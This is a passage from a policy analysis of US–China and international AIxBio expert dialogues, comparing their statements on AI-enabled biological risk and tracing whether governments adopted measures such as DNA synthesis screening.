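Staff drafting explains the omissions less well. Before the July 2025 statement, NTI had published a report on biodesign tools in which managed access was one of two main kinds of protection, alongside safeguards built into the tools. In February 2026, the month of the joint statement with CACDA, Yassif described managed access as an idea that NTI "has championed". She signed both statements, but neither includes managed access. NTI's staff would probably have included it if they had been free to write what they liked. Perhaps CACDA objected,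 or perhaps both sides thought the general phrase "technical guardrails" was enough.

The texts don't consistently reflect their funders' priorities. Sentinel Bio paid for Carter and Butchello's framework, with its firm limits on open release, but it also endorsed INHR's much milder recommendation. FLI paid for the Washington roundtable, and its employee Hamza Chaudhry wrote a background paper for it. Although FLI campaigns on AI risk, Chaudhry reported that tests by RAND and OpenAI had found little or no benefit from the chatbots of the time, and he advised policymakers to be neither complacent nor hyperbolic. Funders may have more influence when they decide which meetings to pay for, but that influence can't be seen in the texts.

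The need for consensus explains more. Nobody had to endorse the Federation's report, so its staff could record that participants disagreed about how much AI helps people do dangerous work. One participant complained that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Some warned that the need for laboratory skills, variability in experiments and poor data still limit what AI can do. Such doubts would have been hard to fit into a short statement that 43 people had to sign.

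But a text with many endorsers isn't always vague. More than 100 people, including Yassif, endorsed the Asilomar entreaty on AI, which proposed access levels for biological data. INHR's 15 endorsers also supported some fairly detailed measures. It seems to matter more whether a proposal would burden some members and not others, as limits on open models would burden Chinese developers. Mandatory screening in both countries would impose similar duties on DNA makers in each.

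The need for consensus is therefore only partly a separate explanation from composition, because who the members are determines what a group can agree on. A group made up entirely of American biosecurity specialists would also need consensus, but it could probably agree on a stricter text about open weights.

Differences in subject and audience explain several of the remaining contrasts. NTI and CACDA were discussing biosecurity in general, so their statement covers mirror life and oversight of dual-use research, and only two of its seven points mention AI. The Federation wrote for one government, so it could complain that responsibility was spread across too many federal agencies, and it did not need a clause about respecting other countries' laws.

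Timing is a weaker explanation. All four texts came out within about seven months. Both statements omit managed access, although the July statement came out before NTI's January 2026 framework and the joint statement with CACDA came out after it. The idea of managed access was also older than either statement.

### What evidence would settle it

An early draft of the NTI–CACDA statement would be the most useful document. If NTI's staff wrote "malicious actors" and the Chinese participants changed it to "non-state actors", that would be strong evidence that composition mattered. If "non-state actors" was there from the start, the drafters might have preferred it, or they might have chosen it because they guessed CACDA would accept it. If they were guessing, composition would still have influenced the text, but only someone who helped write it could confirm that.

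Nobody seems to have published drafts of any of the four texts, minutes of the meetings or a formal dissent. People who joined NTI's and INHR's lists later evidently didn't change the texts, though earlier participants may have.

The Federation's background papers are the closest thing to a draft of the final report. In them, Chaudhry called for more research on testing AI systems for biological risks and complained that several government departments had overlapping responsibilities. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation's staff described DNA screening and safeguards for AI models. Versions of all these points appear among the report's five policy options. Much of the result was therefore in the papers before the discussion began.

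The list of options also leaves out ideas from the papers and the discussion. It omits export controls, which Stephenson had called the most established approach, though he noted that they work poorly against models that people can copy across borders instantly. It also omits disease surveillance and preparedness, which participants had described as an essential layer of defense, and unofficial talks with other countries, which several had recommended. The staff made these choices without explaining them. The papers are imperfect evidence, because at least one footnote cites a source from 2026, so somebody edited them after the meeting.

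The January 2025 meeting between NTI and CACDA covered AI, dual-use research, DNA screening and training. Five of the seven points in the statement that came out a year later match these four topics, and the other two concern non-state actors and mirror life. The co-chairs had therefore settled most of the subjects before the experts met in Beijing, so anything the Beijing discussion added is more likely to be in those two points or in the details of the others.

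To learn more, a researcher could interview the American and Chinese participants separately and ask which proposals failed. The conveners could also publish a list of rejected proposals without naming who made them, which the Chatham House Rule would allow. The list would show whether limits on open models were proposed in Beijing, or help for poorer countries in NTI's forum.

### Did agreement come before the invitation?

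Some of the agreement between the texts may exist because the conveners chose people who already agreed. Selection for agreement is most obvious among signatories, since people who disagreed with NTI's finished statement could decline to sign it. The text helped determine who signed, so the list of signatories can't be used to show how the choice of participants shaped the text.

Five of INHR's 15 endorsers are also organizations whose staff signed NTI's statement: the Tianjin center, Johns Hopkins, Sentinel Bio, Concordia AI and IBBIS. Agreement between the two texts may therefore reflect the views of a small circle rather than a wider consensus between countries. The five organizations are unlikely to explain the texts' differences, such as those on open models, since they supported both.

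The Washington roundtable is a partial exception, because some participants doubted how much AI adds to the risk. They still converged on combining model safeguards with DNA screening, monitoring and preparedness. The Federation hasn't explained how it chose the guests, so it's unclear whether anyone there opposed new safeguards altogether.

Conveners also choose guests to suit a meeting's purpose. In February 2025, NTI and RAND held a workshop in Paris for AI developers, biosecurity experts and policymakers from "advanced industrial economies", according to RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*. The conveners wanted to discuss the role of national AI safety institutes, which few poorer countries had. That purpose may have determined both the guests and the recommendations, in which case a link between the two wouldn't show that one caused the other.

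The same could be true in Beijing. NTI and CACDA wanted a text that experts from two rival countries could sign, and they had good reason to expect agreement on misuse by non-state actors. They may have chosen that subject before they chose the experts.

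## Which recommendations did governments and international bodies take up?

Governments have adopted or proposed several measures that resemble the forums' recommendations, but none seems to have credited a forum. The closest thing to an official endorsement is the 2024 *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*. It comes from a working group of the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries, and repeats six recommendations from NTI's 2023 study, which it names as the source. American and Chinese experts jointly asked governments to make synthesis screening mandatory, but officials had started work on screening before the experts published.

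### Four grades of uptake

A government can take up a recommendation by citing it in a footnote or by writing it into law. The table ranks four levels of uptake by how strong the evidence is that a forum affected policy, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | What an official body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Names the forum or its text | The Global Health Security Agenda group's use of NTI's 2023 study |
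| Appointment | Gives a seat to someone from the forum | A member of NTI's forum and a signatory of its statement on a National Academies committee |
| Matching measure | Adopts or proposes something the forum recommended | American and European steps on synthesis screening |
| Credited measure | Adopts it and names the forum as a source | None known |

A citation shows only that the drafters knew the text and found it useful. An appointment can give someone influence, but the same experience may have led to both the forum invitation and the official post. Beth Cameron and Steph Guerra, for example, had both worked at the White House before they joined the National Academies committee, which would probably have wanted them even if they had not taken part in forums.

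A government measure that matches a forum's recommendation doesn't by itself prove influence. Officials may have had the idea first, or both sides may have taken it from industry practice. Forum organizers also prefer recommendations that governments are likely to accept, so a match may only show that they judged the politics well. Dates can rule out influence when the measure came first, but a later measure may already have been in preparation for years.

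Better evidence of a forum's influence would be an official who named the forum, unusual wording from it that reappeared in a regulation, or a draft that changed after a briefing. But influence can leave no record. If a retired general passes an idea from a Track II meeting to a former colleague, the colleague has little reason to mention where it came from, particularly in Washington or Beijing, where an idea from the other side could be a political liability. The lack of measures credited to the forums is therefore weak evidence that they had no effect.

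### Synthesis screening as a test case

INHR asked governments to establish screening policies in December 2025, and NTI and CACDA asked for mandatory screening in February 2026. Most of the official work predates these requests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, members of the Global Health Security Agenda group called for countries to write standard screening guidance. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued its first guidance for DNA makers in 2010 and revised it in 2023.

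The revised American guidance covers suppliers, makers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA, and their customers, as the Global Health Security Agenda group noted when it commended the text. INHR's request, made two years later, covers the same parties, though INHR's members may have drawn up the list independently.

| Jurisdiction | Position at the start of 2026 | Did it bind DNA makers? |
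|---|---|---|
| United States | Guidance for suppliers and users (2023), and a purchasing rule for federally funded research (2024) that the White House had ordered its staff to rewrite | No |
| European Union | A proposal in the European Commission's Biotech Act (December 2025) | Not until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance for suppliers and users (October 2024) | No |
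| China | A general Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021 | No specific screening duty known |
| India | General rules on biosafety and genetically modified organisms | No specific screening duty known |

Under the American rule of 2024, agencies that funded research were to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders and customers. A supplier that refused to screen would lose those buyers but could still sell to privately funded laboratories. The Global Health Security Agenda group encouraged foreign suppliers to comply so that they could keep selling to American grantees. A Chinese company might therefore have screened its orders because of American policy, without any Chinese law requiring it.

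In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the rule within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen, and for enforcement instead of reliance on the suppliers' own declarations. This is close to what NTI and CACDA recommended, but the plan came out seven months earlier.

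The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in the same month that INHR presented its recommendations. Legislation of that size takes many months to prepare, so INHR's text can't plausibly be the source. The British guidance is more than a year older than either dialogue's text. None of these three governments could therefore have been responding to the recommendations of December 2025 or February 2026, though officials may have heard similar ideas from the same people earlier.

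NTI's older technical work may well have had more effect than the joint statements. In 2020, NTI and the World Economic Forum published a report on a global system for screening DNA orders. NTI then developed IBBIS, a Swiss-based foundation that works on screening tools and standards and became independent in 2024. This work involved DNA companies directly, while few have taken part in the AIxBio forums.

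India and China are better places to look for an effect, because neither already had a specific rule requiring what was recommended. In 2026 Sarawagi and Namdeo were still calling for Indian DNA makers to adopt global standards, which suggests that no Indian law required it. Some Chinese companies screen voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. If China introduced a legal duty to screen customers as well as sequences, CACDA's part in the joint statement would be one plausible explanation. Chinese officials could also be following the American and European examples, so a statement from an official crediting the dialogue would still be valuable evidence.

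### An endorsement in global health

The Global Health Security Agenda's biosafety and biosecurity group is made up of experts and leaders from countries and nongovernmental organizations. It urged governments, industry, scientists and civil society to carry out the study's recommendations, including the one for an international "AI-Bio Forum". The wording is almost identical to NTI's, so there is little doubt that it came from NTI. The endorsement has less force than the number of countries suggests, because a working group issued it and it doesn't commit the partnership's governments to spend money or change a law. The group also supported other organizations' reports in the same sentence. The text doesn't name its drafters, and people close to NTI may have helped write it, since nongovernmental organizations belong to the group.

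The group endorsed NTI's plan for a forum, not anything the forum's members had recommended. The text with the clearest official endorsement therefore came from NTI's 2023 consultations, which were apparently all-Western. The forum's later members, including those from China, India and Nigeria, did not contribute to that text.

In the same statement, the group did support a Chinese contribution, the Tianjin guidelines, which set out ten principles for preventing misuse of bioscience without holding back useful research. The guidelines date from 2021, before any of the AIxBio forums, and the group cited them separately from its recommendations on AI.

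The group also backed two texts from the World Health Organization. One is a 2022 framework on the responsible use of the life sciences, which is too early to reflect the forums' advice. The other, from January 2024, contains more than 40 recommendations on the use of large multimodal models in health care. These models are general-purpose AI systems that handle images and other data as well as text. NTI was still outlining its forum that month. WHO staff have since worked with CEPI and other organizations in this field, but no WHO guidance is known to credit an AIxBio forum.

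### Beside the Biological Weapons Convention

NTI scheduled its Geneva event on the July 2025 statement for lunchtime during an official meeting on strengthening the convention. An event in the same building as the negotiations lets experts from Lagos and Beijing talk to diplomats, but it isn't an action by the treaty's members.

The official reports of such meetings are also a poor guide to influence, because they routinely list the nongovernmental organizations that attended. NTI's name in one wouldn't mean that a state had used its advice. A text is more likely to be taken up if a state sponsors it. For example, China and Pakistan presented the Tianjin guidelines to the treaty's members in a working paper. No state is known to have sponsored any of the AIxBio forums' texts.

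Even a sponsored proposal is hard to pass, because the convention's nearly 190 member states decide by consensus. INHR recommended that governments consider a process for giving the convention scientific support. The members had already argued about such a process for years, and a single objection can block it. If they eventually agree on one, the result will match INHR's recommendation, but the diplomats who negotiated it will deserve much more of the credit.

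### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI summit in November 2023, before NTI's forum existed, governments expressed particular concern in the Bletchley Declaration about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The 28 signatory countries included China and the United States, according to *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers warned more specifically that AI could help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, but China did not join that statement.

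The Seoul wording may also help explain why the NTI–CACDA statement mentions only private attackers. The United States and China had both accepted the term "non-state actors" by 2004, when they voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such groups. The experts may have borrowed established diplomatic language instead of working out a compromise.

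The emphasis had changed by the time India hosted the summit in February 2026. The New Delhi declaration is organized around themes such as wider access to AI, skills, economic growth, science and trustworthy systems, and biological misuse doesn't appear to be among them. At least one session dealt with biological misuse, but it didn't change the main outcome.

Biology thus seems to have become less prominent in the summits' declarations during the two years when the nongovernmental forums were most active. This doesn't show that the forums failed, since each host sets the agenda and India wanted to emphasize development. The result also fits the pattern in regional meetings of lower-income countries. Several Indian specialists take part in the AIxBio forums, but biology still wasn't a priority at the Indian government's summit.

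### Chinese policy

Chinese official guidance on AI addressed biological weapons before the forums' main texts came out. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee in September 2024, warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training data. Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, still treats the spread of knowledge about these weapons as a serious risk.

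These points match the forums' concern about lower barriers and some of their members' support for data filtering. NTI's forum may have influenced the first framework, which came out five months after Chinese experts attended the forum's opening meeting. But if the drafters borrowed the idea, a general debate on AI safety is a more likely source than a biosecurity forum. The framework came out ten months before NTI's public statement, and the American government and AI companies had been describing the same danger since 2023. The Chinese drafters also placed biology among several kinds of weapon, as Zeng and his colleagues later did, whereas the AIxBio forums treat it separately.

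Companies' commitments are less specific. Xu reported that the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, highlighted Framework 2.0 and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. An industry alliance coordinated the commitments, and even their revised version is too vague to require companies to test for biological misuse. As far as is known, neither the framework nor the commitments credit an AIxBio forum.

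### The official US–China dialogue

The two governments held their first talks on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, during trade negotiations in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which reports a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing. Because economic officials lead this dialogue, while the unofficial forums involve retired generals, diplomats and biosecurity specialists, AIxBio specialists would probably have to reach it through other departments.

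Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Biology is not on any published agenda. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions the use of AI to help build biological weapons as one of the risks the countries share, but this is the newspaper's description, not a topic the two sides have agreed to discuss. Before the November talks, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command.

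Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, talked to people on both sides and named three likely topics for the November US–China AI dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: how to classify AI risks by severity, when and how to report incidents, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. The people consulted included core participants in US–China Track II dialogues, though the account doesn't specify which ones. This is modest evidence that the unofficial participants are in touch with people around the official talks, but not that anyone raised biology.

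Officials would be able to discuss biological risk under two of these topics. If the governments try to define a major risk, they will have to decide whether help with a biological weapon counts. Testing before release fits even better, because leading developers already test their models for biological risk. NTI and Concordia AI launched their evaluation group three months before Bessent described his expectations, and INHR had earlier advised governments to share testing methods. However, the Hugging Face attack and other incidents with AI agents had given both governments an obvious reason to discuss testing without prompting from biosecurity experts.

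The incident channel suits biology less well. Governments already have to notify the WHO of outbreaks that could become international emergencies, whatever caused them. An AI channel would be more useful for events that haven't yet made anyone ill, such as a foiled plot or the discovery that a widely available model gave dangerous instructions. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, but his examples didn't include a biological threat.

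Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement, and the article doesn't mention an agreement on biology.

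The separate dialogue between officials was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No public report seems to confirm that the dialogue took place, so it's too early to say whether biology came up.

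### Bodies whose members governments choose

The International AI Safety Report drew on more than 100 experts nominated or supported by over 30 countries and international organizations, according to Xu. The advisory panel for the first edition, in January 2025, had nominees from Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, the Philippines and Rwanda, none of which has an institution on the AIxBio forums' public lists. Governments that can nominate experts don't have to wait for a convener in Washington to invite them.

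But the nominees are mostly AI researchers and technology officials, not biologists, so a virologist in Nairobi or Jakarta may be no more able to take part in discussions of biological risk than before. Nominees may also be careful not to embarrass the governments that chose them, while NTI's signatories could sign a statement as individuals.

The report and the forums share some people. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, signed NTI's July 2025 statement. Governments chose him as chair after the Bletchley summit in 2023, so his appointment doesn't show that they took up the forum's work.

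Bengio's group doesn't make policy recommendations, so it can't adopt the forums' proposals, but it can affect which evidence officials treat as settled. Lead writer Stephen Clare described the aim as a shared evidence base for governments that agreed on few of the technical facts. The 2026 edition of the group's report states the main dangers of releasing open weights, a subject on which INHR's recommendations were very cautious. A group that included Chinese experts could evidently describe the dangers plainly when it didn't have to recommend a response.

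The United Nations has gone further in spreading membership. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Candidates answered an open call instead of being nominated directly by governments, and the secretary-general proposed a list with no more than two people from any country. The forums' conveners could copy the open call without giving governments any say in who took part.

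The UN panel covers only non-military uses of AI. It could examine how a chatbot might help a terrorist, but a state's biological weapons program would fall largely outside its work. It also has to assess AI's economic and social effects, which leaves less room for biology. American opposition will probably limit how much Washington uses the panel's findings. VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and an administration with that view may find it easier to use advice from a private forum with American members than findings from a UN body.
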